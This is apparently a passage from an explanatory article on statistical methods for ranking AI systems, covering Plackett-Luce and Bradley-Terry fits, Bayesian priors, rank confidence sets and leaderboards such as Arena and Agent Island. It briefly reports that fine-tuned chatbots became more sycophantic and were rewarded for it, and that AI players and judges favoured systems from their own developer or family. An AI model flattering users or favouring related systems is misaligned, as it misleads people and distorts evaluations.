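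A formula can also account for grouping by rater. It adds up the differences between actual and predicted stage wins for each rater, then estimates the variance from how much these totals vary between raters. LMArena's Arena-Rank package calculates its intervals from a formula, so anyone using it on votes from a small panel should check whether that formula groups votes by rater.

Small data sets can also produce infinite gaps. In about 1.2% of resamples of the ten rankings, at least one gap is infinite because A always comes first or C always comes last. The standard deviation of the resampled gaps is then useless, but the percentiles are still usable. If a larger share of the fits is infinite, the evaluator needs a prior.

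### Gamma priors and the Gibbs sampler

A Bayesian analysis combines a prior distribution for the worths with the data to get a *posterior* distribution, which describes the worths that remain plausible. Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, found a simple way to draw worths from the posterior.

Each worth w has a gamma prior, whose density is proportional to w^(a−1) × e^(−bw). The number a sets how strongly the prior pulls the worths together, and b sets only their scale. With a = 1, the probability that one system beats another is, before any data, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

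The obstacle is the same as in maximum likelihood: a stage has probability (winner's worth)/W, and the total W ties all the worths together. Caron and Doucet add an unobserved quantity z for each stage, drawn from an exponential distribution with density W × e^(−Wz). Multiplying the two gives

(winner's worth / W) × W × e^(−Wz) = winner's worth × e^(−Wz).

The total has cancelled as a divisor and remains only in the exponent, where it is a sum. The expression therefore splits into a separate factor for each system. Over all stages, and including the prior, the factor for system i is

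wᵢ^(a − 1 + stages won) × e^(−wᵢ × (b + sum of z over the stages where i was available)),

which is another gamma distribution. The program, called a *Gibbs sampler*, alternates between two draws:

1. For each stage, draw z from an exponential distribution whose rate is the total worth then available.
2. For each system, draw a worth from a gamma distribution with shape a + stages won and rate b + the sum of z over the stages where it was available.

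After enough rounds, the worths it produces are draws from the posterior. Each z is the waiting time until the next finisher in the sampling method with exponential times.

A won 9 stages in the ten rankings, so with a = b = 1 the gamma distribution for its worth always has shape 10. If all worths start at 1/3, the z's at A's stages add up to 16 on average, as in the first update of the MM algorithm. If the sum is exactly 16, A's new worth comes from a gamma distribution with mean 10/17 = 0.59 and standard deviation 0.19. The two sums match because replacing each z by its average and each gamma draw by the peak of its distribution gives Hunter's MM update when a = 1 and b = 0. Mollica and Tardella use the same scheme for lists that name only the top few places.

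Because the data determine only ratios of worths, the posterior of the total worth is the same as its prior. Caron and Doucet rescale the worths at each round of the sampler with a fresh draw of the total. This helps it explore faster, but an interval for a single worth then includes variation unrelated to the data. With 49 systems and a = 1, as in Agent Island, the total has a standard deviation of 14% of its mean. An evaluator can avoid this variation by calculating the ratios or rating gaps within each round and taking percentiles of those.

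The curvature of the log-likelihood gives confidence intervals for the classic Bradley-Terry model. Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies*, say that the model provides none, and they propose a Bayesian version with a normal prior on the log-worths for that reason. Their version also treats the 91 pairwise results from running 14 algorithms on one dataset as independent. For evenly matched algorithms, this understates the variance by a factor of 5, and a prior does not correct the error.

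### Shrinkage when a system has few games

GPT-5.4 Pro played one seven-player game in Agent Island and did not win. Maximum likelihood would give it a worth of zero. Murphy used the gamma prior with a = b = 1 and got a posterior mean of 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 3.35.

Those numbers come almost entirely from the prior, which has a mean of 1 and a 95% interval from 0.03 to 3.69. Most players lose any given game, so one loss is weak evidence. The sampler draws GPT-5.4 Pro's worth from a gamma distribution with shape 1 + 0 and rate 1 + z, and z averages about 1/8 if the seven players' worths add up to about 8. The mean is then 1/1.125, or 0.89.

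The ranking by posterior mean puts GPT-5.4 Pro 20th of 49, one place above a Gemini 2.5 Pro preview that won 28 of its 281 games. This is partly because the posterior for a system with little data is very skewed, so a few large values pull up the mean. GPT-5.4 Pro's posterior median is about 0.62, which would put it around 27th. Neither rank is informative, and a leaderboard would do better to leave such a system unranked until it has played more games.

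A stronger prior can even reverse the order of two competitors. The default pseudo-rankings only cut P. J. Jones's lead over Mark Martin from 360 points to 224. When Caron and Doucet estimate *a* from the data, Jones, who ran one race, falls 118 points below Martin, who ran 36. The standard deviation of the log-worth is 0.48 (83 points) for Jones and 0.17 (30 points) for Martin.

### Why a rank is harder to pin down than a worth

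How certain a system's rank is depends on the gaps between systems as well as on the precision of their estimated worths. If the leader is 600 points ahead with a standard error of 100, its worth is known only roughly, but it is almost certainly first. If twenty systems lie within 10 points of one another and each rating has a standard error of 10, the ratings are precise but their order is mostly due to chance.

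The probability that one system is stronger than another is also different from the probability that it wins a given contest between them. In Murphy's posterior, GPT-5.5 has a 99.8% probability of being stronger than GPT-5.2, but a predicted win rate of only 64% in their head-to-head contests. GPT-5.2 has a 66% probability of being stronger than GPT-5.3-Codex, and a predicted win rate of 52% against it.

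Bootstrap percentile intervals for ranks, made by sorting the ratings in every refit and taking percentiles of each system's places, fail for closely matched systems. Chandra and Xie (2025) explain in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* that a rank jumps when two estimates cross, so its errors do not converge to a normal distribution. Ranks from a Bayesian posterior have the same problem.

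If 100 systems are almost exactly equal and their ratings are equally precise, the luckiest will be rated about 2.5 standard errors above the average. Each resample adds new noise to that lucky rating, so the system's resampled places run from about 1st to 36th. This "95%" interval contains its true place, which could be anywhere from 1st to 100th, only about a third of the time. Collecting more votes doesn't help as long as the differences between systems are small compared with the standard errors.

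### Confidence sets for ranks

The sound way to bound A's rank is to calculate intervals for the gaps between A and each of its rivals, wide enough that, with probability 95%, they all contain the true gaps. A's best possible place is 1 plus the number of rivals whose whole interval puts them above A. Its worst possible place is the number of systems minus the number of rivals whose whole interval puts them below A.

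In the ten rankings, each system has two rivals, so a simple correction replaces 1.96 standard errors with 2.24. A's lead over C becomes 250 ± 264 points. This interval includes zero, as do those for the other two gaps, so each system could be first, second or third. If further rankings came in with the same proportions, it would take about 46 of them to settle all three places.

Fan and colleagues (2022) get narrower sets by estimating the multiplier from the data. They multiply each repetition's contribution to the estimation errors by a random normal number, record the largest standardized gap, and repeat with new random numbers. The multiplier is the 95th percentile of these gaps. This does not require refitting the model. The same method can test whether a system belongs in the top ten, or produce a shortlist that contains the whole top ten with 95% confidence.

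The guarantee holds for large samples and under conditions that few leaderboards meet. Every group of M systems must have the same chance of selection, judges must repeat each selected group many times, and the range of log-worths must stay bounded as systems are added. In *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons*, Fan, Lou and colleagues (2023) drop most of these conditions. Groups can differ in size, some can appear more often than others, and one judgement per group is enough, provided that every system appears in enough comparisons. They use the spectral method twice, first with equal weights and then with weights calculated from the first fit, and prove that in the standard random design the second estimate is as precise as maximum likelihood. They also test whether a system's rank, or the membership of the top ten, differs between two data sets. An evaluator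 could use this test to check whether a leaderboard really changed between two months.

Chandra and Xie construct a confidence set for a system's rank without large-sample theory. They treat each choice as determined by a random number between 0 and 1, as in the direct method of drawing a ranking. The numbers are unknown, but their distribution is known, so one can describe a region that contains them with 95% probability. The confidence set contains every rank that is compatible with the observed choices for at least one set of numbers in the region. It therefore contains the true rank whenever the actual numbers lie in the region, however few choices there are. The proof assumes that the model is right and that no two systems are exactly equal.

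They compared this with the 2022 method on ten jokes, with each user choosing the funniest of three for all 120 possible triples:

| Users | Choices | Average places per joke, Chandra and Xie | Average places per joke, Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,200 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 80 | 9,600 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Narrower sets are better only if they still contain the true ranks, which are unknown for the jokes. Chandra and Xie's simulations check coverage, with good results, but none uses the Plackett-Luce model. For 16 populations ranked by their 75th percentile, the sets contained the true rank 98% of the time and averaged 9.4 places in length. Coverage was between 95% and 97% for 14 soccer teams with simulated goal differences, and between 94% and 99% for 20 hospitals with normal errors.

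There are two reasons to doubt the joke result. First, the formula for the Plackett-Luce case sets a separate 95% band for each random number after sorting. The chance that all 1,200 lie within their bands at once is well below 95%, so the proof doesn't cover the region the bands form. Second, the method treats a user's 120 choices as independent, although they all reflect one sense of humor. Fan and colleagues define their method with one random multiplier for each repetition, so if each repetition is one user, that user's choices vary together.

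### How many rankings separate two close systems

For two systems that are compared directly, the number of votes needed is about

**(1,000 / gap in rating points)².**

The 95% interval for the gap between two near-equal systems has an 80% chance of excluding zero when the true gap is about 2.8 standard errors, 1.96 for the interval and 0.84 for the 80% chance. The standard error is 347 points divided by the square root of the number of independent votes, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many votes.

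Full rankings need somewhat fewer judgements, because other systems in the list provide indirect evidence. If all systems in the list are about equally strong and both systems of interest appear in every list, the numbers are:

| Gap | Win rate of the better system | Votes between the two | Rankings of 3 | Rankings of 5 | Rankings of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64% | 95 | 81 | 70 | 59 |
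| 50 points | 57% | 380 | 320 | 280 | 230 |
| 20 points | 53% | 2,400 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,500 |
| 10 points | 51% | 9,500 | 8,100 | 7,000 | 5,900 |

However long the lists are, the number of full rankings needed can't fall below half the number of direct votes. If only the winner of each set of k systems is recorded, separating two systems takes k/2 times as many sets as direct votes. With 12 systems, a 20-point gap therefore needs about 14,000 sets, compared with 1,500 full rankings. Fan and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that top choices have a variance larger by a factor on the order of k. Murphy acknowledges that rewarding only the winner slows skill estimation in Agent Island.

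On a real leaderboard, the rule needs three adjustments. If the two systems mostly meet other opponents, each needs about twice as many votes as the rule gives, or about 4,700 for a 20-point gap. If each rater or prompt supplies m votes with correlation r, the required number of votes is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. Separating one system from all the others at once requires wider simultaneous intervals, which multiply the number by about 1.7 with ten systems and 2.4 with a hundred.

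## Ranking systems from human judgements, model judges and games

Evaluators have fitted worths to rankings by recruited participants, votes on a public website, elimination games between AI systems and the verdicts of AI judges. Some of these projects use the full Plackett-Luce model, others use only its two-item version, and one of the best-known projects with four-way votes uses neither.

### People ranking four systems: PRISM-X

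Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested whether people prefer a chatbot that has adapted to them. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier, and gave each person four systems to compare. The base system was Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy of it further on everyone's ratings from the earlier study, and another copy on the same ratings with a small adjustment learned for each person. The fourth system received a written description of the person in its instructions, a method called prompting.

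Each person had four conversations: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each conversation, the person typed an opening prompt and saw the answers of all four systems side by side, in random positions and under anonymous labels. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes and gave a complete ranking of them.

Technical faults affected 6.7% of the individual chats, and the Plackett-Luce fit uses only the rankings in which all four systems worked, about 1,850 of 2,120. A system that failed on its first answer lost about 56 points on a separate scale from 0 to 100, and the faults hit the copy trained on pooled ratings most often. Leaving them in would have lowered its worth because of server trouble. An evaluator who wants reliability to count should keep such cases. The results were:

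| System | Worth | 95% interval | Rating (base = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with personal adjustment | 0.31 | 0.30–0.32 | 1,060 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 0.30 | 0.29–0.32 | 1,054 |
| Base | 0.22 | 0.21–0.23 | 1,000 |
| Prompting | 0.17 | 0.16–0.18 | 955 |

The ratings in the last column come from the rounded worths, so they can be off by up to about 10 points. From the worths, the pooled fine-tuned system's win rate against the base system is

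0.30 / (0.30 + 0.22) = 0.30 / 0.52 = 0.577,

which matches the 0.58 that Kirk and colleagues report. The two fine-tuned systems are almost level, at 0.31/0.61, or 51%.

It is unclear from the rankings whether the personal adjustment helped at all. Kirk and colleagues also fitted a *rank-ordered logit*, the economists' name for the Plackett-Luce model, to nearly all the rankings, correcting for the faults. It puts the personal version ahead by 0.072 in log-worth (standard error 0.041), or 13 ± 14 rating points. By the sample-size rule of the previous section, separating two systems that close takes about 5,000 rankings of four, and the study had about 2,100.

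The worths also reflect some preferences that an evaluator might not want to reward. The first answers of the fine-tuned systems averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the base system and 262 for prompting. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a person would pick an opening answer as the best by 1.57. After adjustment for length, there was no longer a detectable penalty for prompting in people's choices and rankings, but the personal version kept some of its lead. Fine-tuning also made the systems more sycophantic, and among answers of the same length, people rated the more sycophantic ones higher.

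### Nine million votes between two answers: Arena

Arena (2026), the company formerly called LMArena, runs the largest public example of the two-item model. On its website, people see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. On November 22, 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. The fifteenth-place model had 1,493.

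These gaps are small. A model with a 7-point lead wins 51% of votes against the lower-rated model, and the 34 points between first and fifteenth place correspond to 55%. Detecting a 7-point gap takes about 20,000 direct votes between the two models. The average model on the list has about 43,000 votes, which gives its rating a standard error of roughly 2 points. A newcomer has far fewer, and with 5,000 votes its 95% interval is about ±10 points. An interval that wide around the eighth-placed model's 1,502 points includes every model from third place to fifteenth.

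Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together, with extra terms for influences other than the quality of the model. The log-odds that the left-hand answer wins are

log-worth of left − log-worth of right + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …,

where each x describes something about the vote, such as a difference in length or formatting, and the fit estimates each b along with the worths. If b is 0.2 for the left-hand position, a model wins 55% of its votes from the left against an equal opponent. The fit attributes those extra wins to the position and leaves the worth alone. Arena uses terms for the style of an answer in this way. It left them out of its leaderboard for web search in August 2025, because style had a different effect there.

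Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two further terms, added on May 12, 2026. Since March, the site had turned 10% of single-model chats into votes between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began counting those votes. They favored the left-hand answer and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. The text, vision, search and document leaderboards now include a term to account for each effect.

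Before the fit, Arena also removes votes in which an answer revealed which model wrote it, and votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary. Companies can test a model anonymously before releasing it. Arena labels such a model's score "preliminary" until enough votes have come in after the release.

LMArena's published code also reweights the votes to treat models with few votes fairly. The weights matter in practice because a model's rating depends somewhat on which opponents it met. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, weights that depend only on which two models met would not change the ratings in the long run.

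All of these choices affect the published ratings, so a rating of 1,527 points depends on Arena's voters, prompts and corrections. Two leaderboards built from the same raw votes could differ by more than the 7 points between first and second place.

### Four images at a time: K-Sort Arena

In *K-Sort Arena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a voter enters a prompt, sees an image or video from each of four anonymous systems, and either ranks them or picks the best. Voters see four outputs at once because people can compare images faster than long texts. Li and colleagues use Thurstone's model, although the Plackett-Luce model suits data of this kind. They describe each system's skill by a normal distribution. A system's performance on a given prompt is its skill plus normal noise, and the better performance wins.

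Because Thurstone's model has no simple formula for a whole ranking, the program treats a ranking of four as six pairwise results and adds up their effects on each system's mean and standard deviation. Li and colleagues count a ranking as six comparisons and a pick of the best as three. Under the Plackett-Luce model with evenly matched systems, a ranking of four carries as much information as 3.8 independent pairwise votes, and a pick of the best as much as 1.5. The figures for Thurstone's model are probably similar, so the standard deviations on the leaderboard are likely too small.

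The leaderboard sorts systems by their mean minus three standard deviations. This keeps a new system from reaching the top after a few lucky votes, but a low score can belong to either a weak system or a little-tested one. Li and colleagues also show the mean and standard deviation separately, which readers need to tell the two cases apart.

Li and colleagues say that their method, K-Sort Arena, needs 16.3 times fewer comparisons than Elo ratings. That figure comes from a simulation of 50 systems with a known order, in which they counted the comparisons needed before the leaderboard matched that order exactly and stayed that way. Elo ratings with randomly chosen pairs took 11,692 comparisons, and K-Sort Arena took 716 rankings of four systems each.

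There are several reasons not to expect such a saving in practice. A ranking of four needs four images and a pairwise vote needs two, so the saving in images is 8.2 times. Little of the saving comes from the longer lists, since four-way votes were only about twice as fast as two-way votes with everything else unchanged. The rest comes from choosing opponents better and from replacing Elo's updates, which keep changing the ratings however many results have come in. Chatbot Arena, the obvious rival, was already fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all its votes in 2024 instead of using Elo's updates.

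The simulated voters were also unusually consistent. When Li and colleagues tested their rating method on its own, the better system won every comparison in one version and 95% of them in a noisier one. Real voters prefer a system with a 20-point lead only 53% of the time, so the 716 rankings don't indicate how many votes a real leaderboard needs.

### Ratings that update after every result

K-Sort Arena uses each vote once, to adjust the ratings, and then moves on. Elo ratings work in the same way:

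new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − predicted result).

The actual result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the predicted result is the win probability under the old ratings, and K sets the size of the step. The update takes almost no computation and keeps the ratings current, but the final ratings depend on the order of the results. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings and win five games each. Fitting all ten games at once gives them equal ratings. But if one player wins the first five games and the other wins the last five, updating after each game with K = 32, a common choice in chess, puts the winner of the last five 50 points ahead.

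OpenSkill, the open-source rating library used by the AI benchmark CalBench, applies the same idea to rankings with an update based on the Plackett-Luce model. It takes the number of stages a player won minus the number the model predicted, multiplies this by a step size, and adds the result to the player's rating. Suppose three equally rated players finish in the order A, B, C. Each had a one-in-three chance of winning the first stage, and B and C each had a one-in-two chance of winning the second. A's rating rises by 1 − 1/3, or 0.67 steps, B's rises by 1 − 1/3 − 1/2, or 0.17, and C's falls by 1/3 + 1/2, or 0.83. These numbers are the slopes of the log-likelihood with respect to each player's rating. A full fit finds the ratings at which each player's slopes sum to zero over all the results.

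OpenSkill and K-Sort Arena both update a player's rating in smaller steps as the rating becomes more certain. This weakens the influence of the order of results but does not remove it. Neither system re-evaluates old results. If A beats a newcomer that later turns out to be very strong, A keeps the modest rating increase it received at the time, whereas a full refit would raise A's rating further.

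Updating ratings after each game makes sense for human players, who improve and decline, and for choosing the next opponents while a contest is running. AI systems with fixed weights do not change, so there is no reason to give recent results more weight. A full refit for a leaderboard of a few hundred systems takes seconds, and evaluators should use it for the published ratings. If a system changes but keeps its name, the evaluator can drop its old results or list it as a new system. In July 2026, for example, Arena restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from July 1 onward.

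### AI systems playing each other: Agent Island

In Agent Island, the systems compete directly and also judge each other. For each of 999 games, Murphy drew seven players at random from a pool of language models, 49 in all, and hid their identities. In each of five elimination rounds, every player picks another for a private conversation, makes a pitch to the group and then votes to eliminate someone. The five eliminated players then vote for a winner from the two who remain.

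The model uses only the names of the seven players and the winner of each game, so each game is a single top choice from seven. Murphy's Gibbs sampler gave posterior means of 5.64 for GPT-5.5, the leader, 3.10 for GPT-5.2 and 2.86 for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.5 is about 104 rating points ahead of GPT-5.2, which is 14 ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex.

The leader, GPT-5.5, has a worth of 5.64, which is consistent with its record. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, while a player of average strength would win about one in seven. A player with that worth wins 45% of the time if the worths of the other six add up to about 7, or a little over 1 each, which is close to the average under Murphy's prior. Murphy removed some models from the pool over time because they played badly, cost too much or had unreliable service, but kept their games in the data.

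The fit ignores the order in which the other six players left the game, and that order contains most of the information. For evenly matched players, one top choice from seven gives as much information as 1.7 independent votes, and a complete ranking of seven gives as much as 8.8. Using the finishing orders would raise the information in the 999 games from the equivalent of about 1,700 votes to about 8,800 and cut the standard errors by more than half.

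The loss of information is greatest for weak players. Seven of the 49 models never won, so their ratings depend only on the prior and on how many games they lost against which opponents. The fit treats a model that always left in the first round the same as one that always reached the final and lost. The estimates for these models mainly show that they are not strong.

Murphy rewarded only the winner. An evaluator could keep that rule and still fit a model to the finishing orders, because the published game logs record every elimination. The bottom-up model could describe the five elimination rounds.

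However, a good argument against using the eliminations is that surviving and winning may require different skills, which one worth per model could not describe. A group may vote out a strong player early because it is a threat, and Murphy points out that aggressive play can help a player survive while alienating the eliminated players who choose the winner. If the skills do differ, ratings that used the eliminations would be more precise but would measure something other than the ability to win the game. Fitting the two parts separately would show whether their worths agree. The assumption of fixed worths is also a problem for the winners-only fit, because players voted more often for finalists from their own developer.

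### AI systems as judges

Human rankings are slow and expensive to collect, so many evaluators ask an AI model to judge instead. Kirk and colleagues tested this in their own experiment by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o each participant's profile and asking it to rank the four systems as that person would. They then fitted separate Plackett-Luce models to the human and simulated rankings.

When GPT-4o read the participants' conversations, its worths had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ones and differed from them by about 0.01 on average. But four systems are very few for a correlation, and GPT-4o reversed the order of the top two, whose human worths are only 0.01 apart. When it held its own conversations with the systems, the correlation was 0.98 and the order matched the human one.

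GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individual people's rankings. Kirk and colleagues measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for random ones. Tau between a person's ranking and GPT-4o's simulation of it averaged 0.22 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and 0.11 when it held its own conversations. Tau between people's rankings and their own ratings of the same conversations averaged 0.57. An evaluator might therefore accept simulated rankings for a rough overall order, but should not use them to decide which system suits which user.

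#### Judges of different sensitivity

With several AI judges, the simplest approach is to pool their verdicts and fit one set of worths. This treats a judge who can tell good answers from bad ones like a judge who guesses. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge a number γ, called its sensitivity. If a and b are the worths of A and B, the judge prefers A with probability

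a^γ / (a^γ + b^γ).

If A has a worth of 5 and B a worth of 3, a judge with γ = 1 prefers A 62.5% of the time, as in the ordinary model. A judge with γ = 2 prefers A 73.5% of the time, and one with γ = 0.1 only 51.3%. A lower γ has the same effect as more Gumbel noise in the judge's assessment, so the model extends to full rankings by raising the worths to the power of the judge's γ at every stage. Doubling every γ and halving every log-worth changes no probability, so Xu and colleagues fix the scale by making the γ values multiply to 1.

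The fit estimates the worths and sensitivities together, without needing to know the correct answers. A judge whose verdicts often contradict the order the other judges agree on gets a low γ and so has little influence. In one panel of eight judges, the estimates of γ ranged from 0.046 to 3.5. In simulations with such judges, the ordinary model's confidence intervals missed the true scores more often as the data grew, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

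Xu and colleagues also had ten AI judges assess answers by 20 models from Chatbot Arena's early days. The ordinary fit put GPT-4 third, behind two Claude models, and the fit with sensitivities put it first. Including sensitivities also raised the rank correlation with a fit to human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. The change at the top is weak evidence, since GPT-4 scored 0.728 and the runner-up 0.725, each with a 95% interval of about ±0.21.

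Xu and colleagues also report that the intervals became 5.4% narrower on these data. But the two fits put the scores on different scales. The ordinary scores span 1.93 units and the new ones 1.31. As a share of each fit's span, the average interval grew from 14% to 20%.

#### Judges who prefer the first answer

A low γ can have a cause other than poor judgement. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the judge with a γ of 0.046, a version of DeepSeek-R1. When shown the same two answers in both orders, it picked whichever came first more than 99% of the time.

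Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes the advantage of the first position, but it makes the judge look less sensitive than it is. For example, a judge with γ = 1 that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time multiplies the odds of whichever answer comes first by 9. If the true odds of A over B are 5 to 3, A wins 93.8% of the time when it comes first (odds of 15 to 1) and 15.6% when it comes second (odds of 5 to 27). The average is 54.7%, although the judge's underlying preference for A is 62.5%. A fit to the averages gives this judge a γ of about 0.37 instead of 1.

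Liu and colleagues prove that for answers of nearly equal quality, γ shrinks to about 1 − D² of its value, where D is the chance of picking the first of two equally good answers minus the chance of picking the second. Here D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so γ shrinks to about 0.36 of its value. They checked the formula by estimating the position effects on one set of prompts and the sensitivities on another, and the prediction matched closely across 15 judges. For one of them, Meta's Llama-4-Scout, the estimate of γ rose from 0.36 to 0.67 once the fit included its position effect.

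OSCAR therefore adds terms to the log-odds for position, difference in length, and answers from the judge's own model family. Arena uses the same kind of terms, but OSCAR gives each judge its own values. On four data sets, the position term reduced the error in predicting held-out verdicts by 14% to 23%. On three of those data sets, it changed which three judges an evaluator would drop for low sensitivity. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, it moved GPT-4 ahead of Claude-v1 into first place, which agrees with human votes.

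The correction doesn't make every judge useful. On the held-out prompts, the DeepSeek judge had a sensitivity of zero even with the correction, so dropping it would have been right. Family effects can also be impossible to separate from quality. Liu and colleagues give an example with two model families in which changing the family terms can offset a rise in one family's scores, leaving every predicted verdict the same. Judges unrelated to any of the systems help, because their family term is always zero.

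#### Judges who value different things

Sensitivity can't describe a judge who ranks the systems in a different order, because raising worths to a positive power never changes their order. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to a coding question, where A is correct but terse and B is polished but contains a fatal bug. An expert judge prefers A 62% of the time, while two general-purpose judges each prefer it 15% of the time. Pooling the three gives A a win rate of 31%, and collecting more verdicts only increases confidence in the wrong ranking.

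Their method adds a third component to the scores. Each judge's score for a system is the consensus score multiplied by the judge's sensitivity, plus a term for disagreement that follows a pattern across judges and systems. This is the share of held-out verdicts that each approach predicted correctly:

| Data | Pooled worths | With sensitivities | With disagreement as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 58% | 58% | 65% |
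| MT-Bench | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| Data from Xu and colleagues | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Sensitivities alone hardly improved the predictions, even though they can change a ranking. Modelling the disagreement helped on three of the four data sets. The consensus is still an average over the panel, so in the coding example it puts B first because two of the three judges do. The method shows that the expert disagrees, but the evaluator still has to decide whose opinion should determine the ranking.

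None of these methods can make up for a badly unbalanced panel. Yu and colleagues added a source of verdicts that always favored a fixed group of systems and supplied about as many verdicts as all the other judges combined. On Chatbot Arena, the rankings with and without this source had a rank correlation of 0.17 for their method, 0.06 with sensitivities alone and 0.03 for pooled worths. On the data from Xu and colleagues, the correlation was about −0.33 for all three. Limiting the share of verdicts any one judge supplies is a simpler protection, and it has to be done before fitting the model.

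## Ranking systems from benchmark results

Most comparisons of AI systems use benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers or automatic scores. An evaluator who wants to fit worths must first turn the scores into rankings. The usual way is to rank the systems by their scores on each question and treat each ranking as one voter's ballot.

Each dataset can also provide a single ranking, as in the earlier method of sorting the scores within each dataset, but there are then only as many rankings as datasets. Ranking the systems on each question gives far more rankings, but large benchmarks then dominate. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, pool questions from many sources, including about 13,800 from the general-knowledge test MMLU and 817 from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. If every question has equal weight, MMLU counts about 17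 times as much as TruthfulQA. An evaluator who wants the benchmarks to count equally can weight each question by 1 divided by the number of questions in its benchmark.

### What ranks leave out

Ranking discards the size of each win and every question on which all systems do equally well. Suppose A and B answer 500 questions. Both solve 300, A alone solves 60, B alone solves 40, and neither solves the other 100. A's accuracy is 72% and B's is 68%. The Bradley-Terry model, with ties dropped, uses only the 100 questions that exactly one system solves and puts A ahead by 70 rating points. If the benchmark had another 49,500 questions that both systems solve, A's lead in accuracy would shrink from 4 percentage points to 0.04, but its rating lead would still be 70 points.

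Worths also can't show progress. If every system's accuracy doubles and the order on each question stays the same, the fitted worths don't change.

Ghosh and colleagues accept these losses for two reasons. First, rankings depend less than scores do on details such as the wording of the prompt. They cite work in which image classifiers scored differently on a new test set but kept their order. Second, they hope that ranks make a benchmark harder to overfit. They concede that, in theory, no estimate from ranks can beat the best estimate from the original scores, but they argue that real scores are often so badly calibrated that ranks do better in practice.

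### When answers are only right or wrong

On a question marked right or wrong, the systems that solve it tie for first place and the others tie for last. If A and B solve a question and C doesn't, the ranking is {A, B}, C. One way to fit the Plackett-Luce model is to assume that a full ranking exists behind the marks and to add up the probabilities of all the orders that agree with them. With worths 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this gives

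P(A and B both ahead of C) = 0.300 + 0.214 = 0.514.

For larger groups, the waiting times from the sampling method give a formula with a single integral. If W is the total worth of the systems that failed, the probability that every solver finishes before any of them is

∫ W e^(−Wt) × (product of 1 − e^(−w(i)t) over every solver i) dt, for t from 0 to infinity.

This is the probability of which systems solve the question, given how many do.

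Many programs instead split the result into pairs, here A over C and B over C, and multiply the Bradley-Terry probabilities:

0.714 × 0.600 = 0.429.

The product is too low because the two wins are not independent. When C does badly on a question, A and B both tend to beat it. The products for the three possible pairs of solvers add up to 0.786 instead of 1, so they cannot be the probabilities of the possible outcomes.

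Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, remark that with right-or-wrong answers the Plackett-Luce likelihood reduces to a function of pairwise win counts. A small example shows that it doesn't. Consider two benchmarks of three questions each:

| Benchmark | Who solves each question | Wins of each system over each other system | Plackett-Luce probability |
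|---|---|---|---|
| First | A alone; B alone; C alone | 1 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.030 |
| Second | A and B; A and C; B and C | 1 | 0.514 × 0.325 × 0.161 = 0.027 |

The pairwise win counts are identical, but the probabilities differ, so reducing rankings to pairwise wins is an approximation. Hariri and colleagues state in an appendix that their Plackett-Luce program fits the pairwise wins, which makes it equivalent to Bradley-Terry. Ghosh and colleagues likewise use what they call the pairwise variant of Plackett-Luce. The results that both papers label Plackett-Luce are therefore results for the two-item model.

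The approximation changes the fitted gaps between systems. Suppose the top-down model holds. If exactly one system solves a question, pairing it with each of the others preserves the correct odds, and the fit puts A 89 points ahead of B. If all systems but one solve it, each pair compares the last-place system with one of the others. An earlier section showed that such pairs give biased results, and here they put A 122 points ahead. The same systems would therefore get different ratings on easy and hard questions.

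#### A model that justifies the pairwise fit

The *Rasch model*, which comes from educational testing, suits right-or-wrong answers better. It gives each question a difficulty d, and a system with worth w solves the question with probability w/(w + d). The odds that A alone solves it rather than B alone are then

[w(A)/(w(A) + d) × d/(w(B) + d)] : [w(B)/(w(B) + d) × d/(w(A) + d)] = w(A) : w(B).

Under the Rasch model, a question's difficulty doesn't affect the odds that only system A solves it rather than only system B. If A has a worth of 0.5 and B has a worth of 0.3, they solve a question of difficulty 0.3 with probabilities of 62.5% and 50%, and a question of difficulty 2 with probabilities of 20% and 13%. In both cases, these odds are 5 to 3. If the Rasch model holds, fitting Bradley-Terry to the questions that only one of two systems solves therefore gives consistent estimates of their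 worths, however much the questions vary in difficulty. Confidence intervals still require resampling by question, because all the pairs from one question share the same answers.

### Eight questions that separate accuracy from Bradley-Terry

Dropping ties can change the order of the systems as well as the gaps between them. Hariri and colleagues construct a benchmark of eight questions for three systems, A, B and C. A alone solves three questions, A and B both solve another three, and B and C both solve the last two. In total, A solves six questions, B five and C two.

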